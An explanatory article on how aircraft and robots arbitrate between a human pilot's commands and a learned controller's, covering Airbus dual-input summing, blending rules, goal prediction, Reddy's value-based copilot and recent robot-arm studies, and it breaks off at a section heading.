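# Arbitration between pilot inputs and learned controllers in shared control

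## What must be decided when a pilot and a learned controller both give commands?

In shared control, a person and an automatic controller command the same machine at the same time. In aviation, the machine may be an airliner or a small drone, and the controller may be a *learned controller*, a program that maps observations to commands using what it learned from data or trial and error instead of equations written by an engineer. A learned controller that assists a pilot is called a *copilot*. The aircraft can follow only one command at a time, so it needs a rule for turning the two commands into one, which roboticists call *arbitration*. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025), a review of assistive and rehabilitation robotics, describes arbitration as settling "who controls what and when". A party's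 *control authority* is how far its command can change what the aircraft does.

### Two pilots, two sidesticks

Airliner designers faced this problem without any AI in the cockpit. On an Airbus A320 or A321, each pilot has a sidestick, a short joystick beside the seat. The two sticks are not mechanically linked, and each sends its own electrical signal to the flight control computers. Procedure allows only one pilot to fly at a time, but both can physically move their sticks at once, so the computers need a rule for that case.

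An extract from an airline's operating manual in ATSB's *Control issues during landing and go-around involving Airbus A321, VH-OYF, Sydney Airport* (2026) sets the rule out (ATSB is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the national accident investigator). The computers add the two signals algebraically and cap the total at the equivalent of one stick at full deflection. With full forward as −1 and full back as +1, that is

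command = max(−1, min(1, stick₁ + stick₂)).

If one pilot pulls halfway back and the other a quarter, the aircraft receives three quarters of a full pull. If both pull all the way, the sum is capped at one full pull. If one pulls fully back while the other pushes fully forward, the aircraft receives zero, which neither pilot commanded. In each case, two green lights come on in front of the pilots and a recorded voice announces "DUAL INPUT". Either pilot can end the summing by holding down a button on their own stick, which deactivates the other stick. The voice then announces "PRIORITY LEFT" or "PRIORITY RIGHT".

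In the ATSB's case, a Jetstar A321 was landing at Sydney in June 2025 with the first officer flying. It floated along the runway in a crosswind and drifted left of the centreline, so the captain called for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The first officer set full thrust and raised the nose. The captain, who had not expected any of this, moved the other sidestick as well. For six seconds, starting just above the runway, the aircraft responded to the sum of both pilots' inputs. The captain learned that both sidesticks were in use only from the voice alert, then pressed the takeover button and announced "I have control". The crew retracted the first stage of flap out of sequence during the handover, but the aircraft stayed within its limits throughout.

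The alert exists because pilots can learn little about each other's inputs from the sticks. According to BEA's *Dual inputs*, a safety article from the French accident investigation authority, a pilot with an independent sidestick can hardly see what the other pilot's hand is doing and feels no force from it.

Other manufacturers chose other rules. The control columns of a Boeing 777 normally move together, but they separate when the pilots push against each other hard enough (a difference of 23 kg in pitch), and the aircraft then uses the arithmetic mean of the two positions. The columns of the ATR 72, a turboprop, also separate under opposing force, and each then moves only the half of the elevator on its own side. If one pilot pulls fully back while the other side is centred, the result is a full pull under the Airbus sum but half a pull under a mean.

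For human crews, arbitration between dual inputs is a fallback. The BEA reports that at one airline, dual inputs occurred on the Boeing 777 fleet at a rate of 0.4 per 1,000 flights in 2022, compared with 0.44 on the Airbus fleet. Certification rules reflect that rarity. In 2014, opposing inputs by two pilots overstressed the tail of an ATR 72, and a cabin crew member was injured. The ATSB noted afterwards that the design standard required controls strong enough to survive dual inputs, but did not require designers to consider how such inputs affect the aircraft's handling. It also warned that dual inputs could leave a crew struggling to control an ATR 72. The manufacturer disputes that analysis, saying that large transport aircraft are designed on the assumption that one pilot is flying, with procedures to rule out dual inputs.

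That assumption is reasonable for two trained people who can talk to each other, but it fails when one of them is replaced by a learned controller designed to issue commands at the same time as the pilot. Simultaneous commands occur on roughly one airline flight in 2,500, but with such a controller they occur many times a second.

### A learned controller in the second seat

*Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018) describes an experiment in which people had to land a real quadrotor, a Parrot AR-Drone 2, on a small square pad with its camera pointing at a particular object, such as a red chair. The pilots steered by keyboard and saw only the view from the drone's camera, so they could aim the camera easily but had trouble finding the pad. The learned copilot had the drone's position, orientation and velocity, and the location of the pad, but no information about which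 object the pilot wanted to look at.

Such a copilot relies on a *policy*, a rule that determines which action to take in the current situation, such as which command to send for a given set of readings. In a learned controller, the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula with numbers that training adjusts.

One way to train a policy is *imitation learning*. Engineers record skilled pilots landing the drone many times, then adjust the network until its commands match the pilots' in the same situations. The trained policy can work well in situations with many recordings, but it also reproduces the pilots' habits.

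*Reinforcement learning* needs no recordings. The program tries commands, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and shifts towards commands that bring more reward. Reddy's reward has two parts:

R = R_general + R_feedback.

The general part covers things any pilot would want, such as avoiding collisions, and a programmer can write it in advance. The feedback part has to come from the pilot, because nobody else knows whether the red chair was the right object. The pilot might press a button once per attempt to mark success or failure.

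Reddy's copilot learns an *action-value function*, usually written Q(s, a). It estimates how much reward will follow in total if the aircraft takes action a in situation s and the controller acts well from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for this step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the drone hovers a metre to the left of the pad. With invented numbers, moving right might have a value of 8, staying put 5, and moving further left 1. An action-value function assigns a value to every available command, including the pilot's, so when the two commands disagree it gives an estimate of how much worse the pilot's choice is. A policy alone gives only its own recommendation.

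Reinforcement learning takes a great many attempts, and Reddy calls the burden on human users the method's major weakness. The drone's copilot was therefore trained in simulation first, with no person involved. Researchers also use a *simulated pilot*, a program that produces pilot-like commands, perhaps with delays or mistakes built in. Reddy tried simulated pilots in Lunar Lander, a simple video game about landing a spacecraft. These programs are inexpensive to run and can make many attempts, but they react to assistance only as programmed, so a good result with one is weaker evidence than the same result with a person.

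### Where the two commands meet

Designers must decide where in the control system to combine the pilot's commands with the learned controller's. Farhadi and colleagues note that a shared system can combine forces, velocities or positions, depending on the application. In an aircraft, this gives three possible places to combine the commands.

The two commands can be combined as forces on the stick. The controller drives a motor that pushes on the stick while the pilot holds it, and the stick's resulting position is the only command the aircraft receives. The pilot feels any disagreement as a force on the hand, and can yield to it or override it by pushing harder.

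The two commands can also be combined as signals, somewhere between the stick and the control surfaces (the moving parts of the wings and tail that steer the aircraft). Airbus uses this arrangement. The stick moves exactly as it would if the pilot were flying alone, and computers combine its signal with another one. Corrections can be very fast, but the pilot can't feel them through the stick.

The remaining place to arbitrate is the target that an autopilot follows, such as a heading, a height or a velocity. On Reddy's drone, for example, the pilot's keys set a velocity, and onboard electronics work out how fast to spin each rotor. A copilot that changes the requested velocity leaves those electronics to balance the drone, so a poor arbitration rule is more likely to send the drone to the wrong place than to tip it over.

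A pilot and a learned controller don't need arbitration if they control separate aspects of the task. Farhadi and colleagues describe schemes that divide control between a person and a robot in this way, for example between the position of a robot hand and the force of its grip. The pilot of the landing drone could have sole control of which way it faces, and the copilot sole control of where it goes. But if a wall hides the chair from one side of the pad, the pilot also needs some control over position, so arbitration is needed again.

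### Four rules for one landing

The pilot might press a key to command 1 metre per second forward, to bring the chair into view, while the copilot commands 1 metre per second to the left, towards the pad.

*Blending* sends the drone a weighted average of the two velocities. The weight on the copilot's command is the *controller share*, w, which runs from 0 (pilot alone) to 1 (controller alone). With w at 0.5, the drone moves diagonally at about 0.7 metres per second.

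*Gating* gives one party full authority when a condition is met. For example, the learned controller might take over once the drone is less than a metre above the landing pad.

A *partial veto* blocks or limits only the unsafe part of a command and passes the rest. For example, if the pilot asks for forward motion and a dangerously fast descent, the drone moves forward as asked but descends slowly.

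An *override* is an action the pilot uses to take authority back from the controller, such as holding down a key that blocks its commands.

One aircraft can combine several of these methods. A drone might blend commands on the way to the pad, gate them for the last metre, and accept an override throughout. The arbitration rule can also be learned, like the controller itself, instead of being a fixed formula. *Adaptive Human-Robot Policy Blending for Shared Control Teleoperation* (Oh, 2024), a dissertation on remotely operated robots, treats arbitration as the task of a third agent between the human and the autonomous agent, and trains one version of it by reinforcement learning.

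### Why learning makes the choice harder

The first officer at Sydney had a written limit of no landings with a crosswind component above 20 knots. An airline can set such a limit for a person because pilots' abilities tend to fall off in familiar ways as conditions get worse. Nobody knows quite where to set one for a learned controller, because its competence depends on what its training covered. It may handle a strong wind like those in its training and then fail in a light one from an unfamiliar direction. Simulation helps only as far as the simulator resembles the world, and Reddy concedes that a faithful one is often difficult to build. A controller's estimate of the pilot's intent can be uneven in the same way. Farhadi and colleagues, writing about assistive devices and not aircraft, report that learned methods for inferring a user's intent can be very accurate with enough training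 data but do poorly on intentions missing from that data. Pilots form new intentions all the time, as in Reddy's example of a drone pilot who is following a herd of animals and switches to one that unexpectedly looks injured.

This matters more because the controller gives no reliable sign that it is in a situation it can't handle. A neural network outputs a number for any input, so an action value of 8 in a scene unlike anything in training looks the same as an 8 based on thousands of landings. Many arbitration schemes nevertheless rely on confidence. Farhadi and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a controller receives a larger share of the command when it is more confident in its guess about the user's goal. If that confidence is misplaced, the design gives the controller more authority when it should have less.

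A pilot who doubts a human colleague can ask what is going on, and airline procedure prescribes the words for transferring control ("I have control", "You have control"). A trained network consists of numerical parameters, which contain no comparable statement of its reasons. Farhadi and colleagues warn that systems that make opaque decisions, or often override the user without clear justification, frustrate people and reduce their trust. Without an explanation, a pilot may be unable to tell for the first second or so whether a correction will prevent a crash or cause one.

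Another decision is whether the controller should use the pilot's command as an input. The Airbus rule uses each stick signal once, as an order to include in the sum. Reddy's copilot also uses the pilot's input as data. At every step, the program combines the pilot's current action with its readings of the drone's position and motion, and feeds the combined list to the network. This lets the copilot pick up something about the pilot's goal without anyone stating it. For example, repeated key presses that turn the camera to the right are evidence about where the chair is. It also means that the controller share does not fully measure the pilot's influence. Even with w at 1, the pilot's keys could still steer the drone indirectly by changing what the copilot commands, though whether they steer it the way the pilot meant depends on the training.

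### The pilot's feedback loop

Flying by hand is a feedback loop in which the pilot makes an input, watches what the aircraft does, and corrects the next input. Over a few minutes, the pilot also learns how the aircraft responds, such as how far it drifts after a half-second key press.

An arbitration rule can break the loop between the pilot's commands and what the pilot sees, without anyone noticing. If a drone pilot presses left and the learned copilot substitutes a hover, the camera picture stays still. The pilot can't tell whether the cause is wind, a delay in the radio link, too short a press, or the copilot, and the natural reaction to most of these is to press for longer. If the copilot then stops correcting, the drone receives a much bigger command than the pilot would have given it alone. The BEA, drawing on an analysis Airbus published in 2006, describes a similar problem between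 two human pilots. The pilot who is not flying sometimes makes a brief input to correct the flight path. This usually does little harm, unless the pilot who is flying is surprised by the aircraft's behaviour, doesn't know the cause, and starts to counter it.

In discussing training, Reddy makes the general point that people rely on feedback from their own actions to control anything in real time, so a copilot that consistently discards the pilot's inputs will make those inputs worse. This is one reason Reddy chose a learning method that lets the designer keep the executed action close to the pilot's. Some popular reinforcement-learning algorithms offer no guarantee about how often the pilot's input goes unused. Worse inputs also hurt the copilot, which infers the goal from them. When the pilot is jabbing at the keys to get some response from the drone, the inputs give the copilot little information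 about the red chair.

Designers can restore some of the missing information through forces on the stick or an alert like the Airbus voice. The captain at Sydney, who had nearly 6,000 hours of flying experience, did not notice making an input until that voice alert sounded.

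## How does blending combine two commands, and when does it fail?

The formula for blending two commands is

u = (1 − w)·u_pilot + w·u_controller

Here u is the command the aircraft receives and w is the controller share. If the pilot steers 10° off the best heading and the controller steers exactly along it, w = 0.5 halves the error to 5°. Blending appeals mainly because the pilot can be less precise and still arrive. Because the two weights add up to 1, the blend is never larger than the larger of the two commands, so it doesn't need the cap that Airbus puts on its sum.

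Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) point out in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that several rules that look different are blends with a particular choice of w. Gating, for example, is a blend in which w jumps between 0 and 1. The formula doesn't specify what the controller should command or how large w should be. To choose both, Dragan and Srinivasa propose predicting the person's goal, then setting w according to the confidence in that prediction.

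### From a guess about the goal to a weight

Dragan and Srinivasa worked with a robot arm, but the method carries over to a drone with two landing pads in view. The simplest guess is that the pilot wants the nearer pad. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call this "amnesic" prediction, because it ignores how the robot got to where it is. Their better method uses the path so far, and marks a goal down if that path would be a long way round to it:

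P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) · e^(−detour)

The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of getting from here to the goal, minus the lowest cost of getting there directly from the start. (This is a simplified form of their equation.)

Suppose pad A is 5 metres from the take-off point and pad B is 8 metres from it. The drone has flown 3 metres straight towards B, so it is now 4 metres from A and 5 metres from B. The amnesic guess is A, the nearer pad. But reaching A by this route means flying 7 metres instead of 5, a detour of 2 metres, while the route to B has no detour. If both pads were equally likely at the start and each metre of detour divides a pad's likelihood by e, the probability of B is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

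Once it has a goal, the controller plans a route there, and the first step of that route becomes u_controller. The confidence can be the probability just calculated, or something cruder. In their experiments, Dragan and Srinivasa used

c = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cut-off. With D at 10 metres, confidence is 0.5 at 5 metres and 0.8 at 2 metres. This measure rises whenever the drone gets close to the predicted pad, even if the prediction is wrong.

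Two commands can also cancel out. If the pilot commands 1 metre per second to the left, the controller commands the same speed to the right and w is 0.5, the drone hovers. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the person can always get moving again with a different command, apart from contrived cases such as a controller that exactly cancels every command it receives. Their proof doesn't guarantee that the resulting motion is safe.

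### Timid and aggressive assistance

Dragan and Srinivasa then tested how steeply w should rise with confidence. Eight students steered a robot arm with the tracked movements of their own arms, trying to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In the timid mode, w rose with confidence but levelled off before the robot had full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold. The researchers gave the robot the right goal in half the trials. In the rest, it headed for the wrong object until the student's arm came closer to the right one.

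When the robot had the right goal and the object was hard to reach, every student was faster with aggressive help. Timid help was faster when the robot had the wrong goal. On easy tasks with the right goal, the two modes took about the same time and students disagreed about which was better. Some preferred the timid mode because they felt more in control.

Over all the trials, the aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer, a large difference when the average task took about 28 seconds. But the robot was wrong half the time by design. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That threshold comes from a study of eight students, who could correct the robot's errors at leisure and lost only time by doing so. A pilot who has to override a wrong prediction beside a wall could crash, so a drone's controller would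 have to be wrong less often than that to justify the aggressive mode.

Aggressive help also degraded the input it relied on to predict the students' goals, because they moved less precisely when the robot was doing most of the work. A few followed the robot's motion without realising that they weren't in control. Dragan and Srinivasa's short account of the same study, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, adds that users who had seen the robot go wrong didn't trust the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right.

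### Flying into the tree

Blending can fail even when the controller has the right goal. Suppose the landing pad is behind a tree. The pilot steers 20° to the left of the tree and the controller 20° to the right. Both routes are safe, but with w at 0.5, the drone flies straight ahead and hits the tree.

Other weights don't help much. With angles to the right counted as positive, the drone's heading is roughly 40w − 20 degrees. If the tree and a safety margin block everything within 10° of straight ahead, any w between 0.25 and 0.75 is dangerous. Below that range the pilot gets little assistance, and above it the controller overrides the pilot's good choice. A w that rises smoothly with confidence can make things worse, because the heading then crosses the blocked angles as it moves from the pilot's side to the controller's.

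The pilot may notice and steer harder. Aronson and Short (2024) found that people change their inputs to overcome assistance that pulls towards the wrong goal. In one of their two studies, participants steered a ball on a screen to pop bubbles. With w at 0.5 and the controller commanding 20° right, the drone pilot has to command 60° left to fly 20° left. If the controller then switches to the left-hand route, the drone turns 40° left, twice as far as the pilot intended.

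### Two safe routes and one average

Averaging is a sensible way to combine two noisy readings of a single quantity, such as two thermometers in one room. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, shows that blending amounts to the same calculation. Suppose the controller's plan is a bell curve around one best heading, with variance σ², and the score for agreeing with the pilot is a bell curve around the pilot's heading, with variance γ. The most probable compromise is then a blend with

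w = γ / (γ + σ²).

The controller gets a larger share when its plan is sharper (small σ²) and a smaller share when the system is designed to stay close to the pilot (small γ). If the two variances are equal, w is 0.5.

The thermometer analogy fails for the tree because there are two right answers. A good planner's scores for the possible headings peak on each side of the tree and dip in the middle. Blending averages only the controller's highest-scoring heading with the pilot's command, so the result can fall in the dip. Trautman proves that whenever the pilot's or the controller's predicted plans have more than one peak, blending is generally not the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement with the pilot, however one defines agreement.

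Trautman's alternative keeps all the peaks and scores each route on its own merits and on its closeness to what the pilot asked for. In simplified form,

score = β · e^(−x²/2s²),

where β is the controller's weight for the route, x is the angle between the route and the pilot's heading, and s sets how quickly the score falls as that angle grows. Say the controller gives the right-hand route 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4, and s is 10°. The left-hand route matches the pilot's heading, so it keeps its 0.4. The right-hand route is 40° away, which cuts its score to 0.6 × e⁻⁸, or about 0.0002. The drone goes left as the pilot asked, and the controller can still help it clear the branches.

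Trautman also objects to Dragan and Srinivasa's proposal to predict a goal from the pilot's commands and then blend the resulting plan with those same commands, because this counts the evidence twice. A command to the left first shifts the predicted goal to the left, then pulls the average left again. A designer could try to compensate by adjusting w, but Trautman sees no statistically sound way to work out by how much. The statistical objection is fair, but it doesn't show that a system tuned by trial and error would perform badly.

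Designers might instead add a collision guard to the blend. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) considers one that ignores unsafe human commands. It would protect a car whose distracted driver panics and jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic. It wouldn't save the drone, because the pilot's command was safe and only the average was dangerous. The guard would have to check the blended command too.

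Trautman also objects that guards discard what the person knows. A driver merging into heavy traffic may make eye contact with another driver and see that a gap is about to open. If the controller can't find a route it rates as safe enough, the guard rejects the driver's command and the car doesn't merge. Trautman's method would keep the merge as an unlikely option, and the driver's command could raise the merge's score enough for the car to take it.

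Delays cause a related problem for remote pilots. In another of Trautman's examples, an operator sees a gap between obstacles closing and steers right, but the command arrives a second late and the link then drops. A blend that sets w by confidence gives the old command less weight and favours the controller, which can't yet detect the movement and heads for the closing gap.

All of this is theory, since Trautman ran no experiments for the 2015 paper and the 2016 paper argues from drawn scenarios. The 2016 paper claims that the method works as well as any possible approach, but this requires the right probabilities, and Trautman acknowledges that nobody knows the full distribution in advance. A learned controller would have to estimate it, including the probabilities of routes that were rare in its training data. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on shared control for navigation,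 other researchers have since applied the framework to wheelchairs.

### Acting before the goal is clear

Javdani and colleagues, in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), avoid committing to a single goal. Their controller keeps a probability for each goal the person might have and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of P(goal) × (cost of reaching that goal after the action)

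An exact solution would have to account for everything the controller might later learn about the goal, which takes far too much computation. Hindsight optimisation is a shortcut that scores actions separately for each goal, as if the controller will know the true goal from the next step onwards. Its weakness is that the controller never takes an action just to find out what the person wants.

If there are two pads behind the tree, one on each side, there might be a 60% chance that the pilot wants the left one. With invented penalties of 2 for flying toward the pad the pilot wants and 6 for flying toward the other, going left has an expected penalty of 3.6 and going right has one of 4.4. Flying into the trunk has a penalty of 100 whichever pad the pilot wants, so the controller never chooses it, although averaging the left and right commands would have selected that heading. While the tree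 is still far away, flying forward has a low penalty for both pads, so the controller can start helping before it knows which one the pilot wants. Reddy's copilot also compares the values of commands instead of averaging them.

In a user study, Javdani and colleagues compared this method with one that predicts a goal and then blends. People teleoperating a robot arm finished their tasks faster and gave fewer commands with the new method, but their ratings were mixed because they had to give up control for speed. Some students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study had preferred to keep control, choosing the timid mode even when it was slightly slower.

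Oh's dissertation keeps the weighted average but trains a third agent to arbitrate, giving the human more authority where the path forks. The system combines the directions the robot might take for all the possible goals or routes into one distribution and checks how many peaks it has. Several peaks indicate a decision point, where the agent earns more reward for following the human, whereas it earns more for following the robot when there is only one peak.

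At the tree, w would drop as the drone approached the fork, the pilot's command would take it left, and w would rise again once only one route remained. The pilot would be unassisted for a short time, which is one of the drawbacks Trautman described. This suits a pilot who can see the tree but is risky for one who can't. The method also requires the controller to predict both routes. If it were trained only on right-hand routes, its predictions would have a single peak at the tree, and w would stay high. Oh and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with simulated users, so we don't yet know how a pilot would respond to a controller that reduces its influence at every fork.

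### How 2026 systems set the weight

Designers have tied w to many other things. Farhadi and colleagues mention distance to obstacles and game-theoretic models that treat human and robot as players with different objectives. Two systems from 2026 calculate w largely from the commands themselves, without predicting a goal. Both were built for robot arms, not aircraft.

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, use blending to collect training data. A learned policy moves the arm, and a person steps in when it makes a mistake. During the correction, the robot carries out a blend of the two commands, which then becomes a new training example. Three measurements determine w:

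- S, the agreement between the commands, is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
- C, the policy's confidence, falls as the current situation gets further from the training data.
- M is the size of the person's input, from 0 to 1.

The formula is

w = f(S − M) · f(C − M), with f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))).

The function f rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as x passes 0.5. The controller's share is therefore high only if the commands agree, the situation is familiar and the person is pushing gently. The system calculates w separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and averages each new value with the previous one so that authority doesn't shift abruptly.

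At the tree, the two commands are 40° apart, so S is 0.77. In a familiar scene (C = 1), if the pilot and the controller both command a fifth of full speed, w settles at 0.63 and the drone flies about 5° to the right of straight ahead, into the tree. If both command half speed, w falls to 0.04 and the drone passes about 18° to the left. Whether the drone hits the tree depends on how hard the pilot pushes, because the cosine doesn't reflect what lies between the two headings.

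The main results are for the policy working alone after retraining. After five rounds of corrections by two of the authors, the policy trained on blended corrections succeeded in 50% of attempts at scooping almonds into a bag, compared with 15% for a policy trained with the person in full control during corrections. For putting a can in a cupboard, the success rates were 70% and 40%. These results show that blended commands can make good training data, but they don't measure how well people and robots perform while sharing control. Fourteen novices completed the tasks faster with blending than with full control during corrections, though the study found no clear difference in their workload.

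A smaller test in simulation is more relevant to flying. Smith and colleagues measured how long the robot's motion took to come within 20% of the commanded direction and speed after a person started a correction. The median was 0.15 seconds when the person took over completely, 0.20 seconds with the three-part formula and 1.15 seconds with w fixed at 0.5. At 10 metres per second, a drone would travel 2 metres in 0.20 seconds and 11.5 metres in 1.15 seconds.

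Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blend a person's commands with those of a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policy has full control until the person touches the controls. Zhou and colleagues compared three rules for what happens then. Takeover sets w to 0, which is gating. Equal blending sets it to 0.5. The cosine rule sets it by agreement, with θ as the angle between the two commands:

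w = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

Fourteen people tried the rules in simulation and 13 on a real arm, with tasks such as stacking cups. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Who controls the arm | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Cosine rule | 75.0% | 67.2% |

On the real arm, a policy that nearly always failed alone still made people much more successful under all three rules. Takeover, which never averages the commands, had the highest success rate there, but the tests compared each rule only with the person alone, so they don't show that takeover is the best rule. In simulation, equal blending did no better than the person alone. One simulated task required long movements directly against the policy's direction, which Zhou and colleagues suggest is why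 equal blending didn't reduce people's workload. A highly experienced robot operator with quadriplegia also tested the rules. He completed the tasks faster with shared control but ranked steering by himself as his favourite method.

The cosine rule would get the drone past the tree by overruling the pilot. When the commands are 40° apart, it sets w to 0.99, so the drone goes right. To lower w even to 0.5, the pilot would have to steer 70° left, at right angles to the controller's command, and the result would be another equal blend. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that blending can drive an object into an obstacle when the policy is going round one side and the person wants the other. Their users could escape by steering directly against the policy, which brings w close to 0 and moves the arm back the way it came. A hovering drone could also retreat this way, but an aeroplane couldn't because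 it can't fly backwards.

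## When does a learned controller accept or replace the pilot's command?

With blending, the drone hit the tree because it followed a heading that neither the pilot nor the controller had commanded. A controller can avoid this by testing the pilot's command. If the command passes, the aircraft executes it unchanged; otherwise, the controller sends a different command or none. The test is hard to choose because a strict one overrides a competent pilot and a lenient one lets a poor pilot crash.

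### A tolerance for imperfect commands

Reddy's copilot tests commands with its action-value function, the estimate of how much reward will follow each action. Because the pilot's input feeds into that function, a press to the left may raise the value of moving left. At every step, the program does four things:

1. It estimates the value of each available action.
2. It subtracts the lowest of these values from all of them.
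3. It discards every action whose remaining value is less than (1 − α) times the best one.
4. It executes whichever surviving action is most similar to the pilot's command.

The tolerance, α, runs from 0 to 1. In symbols, an action a survives in situation s if

Q(s, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) · (Q_max − Q_min).

Suppose four actions have values of 10, 8, 4 and 0, and the pilot commands the one worth 4. With α at 0.3, the threshold is 7, so only the first two actions meet it, and the copilot replaces the pilot's command with whichever of them is more similar to it. With α at 0.6, the threshold drops to 4 and the pilot's command just meets it. Only the best action meets the threshold at α = 0, while every action does at α = 1, which gives the pilot full control.

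The controller replaces a command that fails the test with the most similar action that passes, which isn't always the action with the highest value. Reddy measures similarity by counting the parts of the two actions that match. On the landing drone, each of the 18 actions combines one of six movements (left, right, forward, back, descend or hover) with one of three rotations (clockwise, anticlockwise or none). If the pilot commands "left, clockwise" and every action with a leftward movement fails the test, "forward, clockwise" is a closer match than "forward, anticlockwise" because it keeps the camera turning the way the pilot wanted.

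Step 2 subtracts the lowest value because values can be negative. Without this, if the four values were −2, −4, −8 and −12, the threshold at α = 0.3 would be 0.7 × −2 = −1.4, and even the best action would fail. Subtracting −12 from each value restores 10, 8, 4 and 0.

Subtracting the lowest value also means that a fixed tolerance α doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of risk, because the worst available action helps set the standard for the others. If the last action in the example were a disaster worth −90 instead of 0, the values after subtraction would be 100, 98, 94 and 0. The pilot's command would then pass easily at α = 0.3, although it's no better than before. When the choice barely matters, as with values of 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7, the same α rejects everything except the best action.

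The copilot also decides afresh at every step, 50 times a second in the video game Reddy used for testing. At the tree, it could accept the pilot's left turn at one step and replace it with a right turn at the next. If that kept happening, the drone would weave straight ahead into the trunk, much as if the two commands had been blended.

### Simulated pilots with different faults

The game was Lunar Lander, in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The copilot had the lander's position and motion but not the location of the flags. Reddy paired it with simulated pilots that had different faults:

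- The laggy pilot flies well but has an 85% chance at each step of repeating its last action.
- The noisy pilot flies well but takes a random action 30% of the time.
- The sensor pilot fires the side thruster that pushes towards the flags and never uses the main engine. It shows where to go but can't fly.

| Simulated pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
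|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (copilot alone) | – | 2.6% | – | 15.6% |
| Sensor | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Laggy | 15.0% | 28.7% | 75.0% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 15.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% |

The copilot was much better at preventing crashes than at getting the lander to the flags. With its help, over half of the laggy pilot's flights neither succeeded nor crashed. A simulated pilot without these faults succeeded on 72% of its solo flights and crashed on 3%.

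When Reddy varied the tolerance α, the best setting depended on the pilot. An α of about 0.5 suited the laggy and noisy pilots, whose commands are often good enough to execute. The sensor pilot did best with α at 0, which makes sense because its commands are useful only as evidence about the goal.

Reddy then tested each copilot with pilots it hadn't trained with. The sensor pilot succeeded 46% of the time with the copilot trained with it. This is far above the 6% in the table, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. With the copilots trained with the laggy and noisy pilots, the sensor pilot succeeded only 0% and 10% of the time, respectively. Those copilots had learned to correct someone who was mostly flying well, while the sensor pilot only indicated a direction.

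A copilot trained without a pilot helped the laggy pilot almost as well as one trained with it, with success rates of 29% and 31%. Reddy suggests that copilots could therefore do most of their training without people, followed by a little fine-tuning with the real pilot. But the noisy pilot succeeded only 4% of the time with the copilot trained alone, compared with 21% with a copilot trained alongside it, so some pilots may need a lot of fine-tuning.

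A later comparison shows how much the choice of simulated pilot can affect results. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) reports an average landing error in simulation of 0.08 metres for its own assistant, compared with 0.33 metres for Reddy's method and 0.40 for one by Javdani and colleagues. The paper's simulated pilots flew to the pad and then descended, while the earlier methods were based on simulated pilots that headed directly for the goal. The paper attributes the earlier methods' errors partly to this mismatch, which probably gave the new assistant an advantage in the test.

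### Twelve players and four drone pilots

Reddy tested the copilot with 12 people playing Lunar Lander. Each had 20 practice flights, then flew 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot, in varying order. Reddy strengthened the lander's legs because the standard game was too hard for people, and set α at 0.6 by judgement. The copilot significantly increased every player's successful landings and significantly reduced their crashes. Players found it particularly helpful for avoiding crashes. They also found it somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the lander, which slowed the descent.

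The players and copilot together also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often too. The copilot couldn't see the flags, and a lander takes fewer risks when it stays steady without trying to reach a particular spot. In the simulated tests, the copilot alone crashed in under a sixth of its flights but almost never succeeded. A design chosen only to minimize crashes would leave out the pilot, and the lander wouldn't reliably reach the right place. Some of the extra crashes may also have come from bad commands that the tolerance let through, since the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

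Reddy made one exception to the tolerance. When the player wasn't pressing any key, α dropped to 0 and the copilot took over. But a player might want the engines off for a moment, so Reddy added a key for doing nothing, which the copilot tested like any other command.

The real drone used a simpler scheme. Four people attempted the landing task indoors, where motion-capture cameras tracked the drone's position. Each person had two practice flights, then flew 20 times alone and 20 times with the copilot, with 30 seconds for each flight. The copilot first trained in a simulation that treated the drone as a single point and left out wind and sensor errors. Reddy then fine-tuned it on each person's flights. People rarely reached the pad alone but reached it consistently with the copilot, which also made them significantly more likely to succeed. The human-copilot teams again did better than the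 copilot alone but crashed more often, where a crash meant landing off the pad or leaving the flight area.

In these flights, α was 1 while the pilot was pressing a key and 0 otherwise. The value test therefore never rejected a command. Any key press went straight through, however low its value, and the copilot flew the drone when the pilot released the keys. People took turns with the copilot, usually rotating the drone to aim the camera first and then letting the copilot fly to the pad. Reddy describes the evidence from four people as mainly anecdotal. It suggests that a person who knows the goal and a controller that can land work well together, but the evidence for judging a pilot's commands by their value comes only from the game.

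### Blocking a command without replacing it

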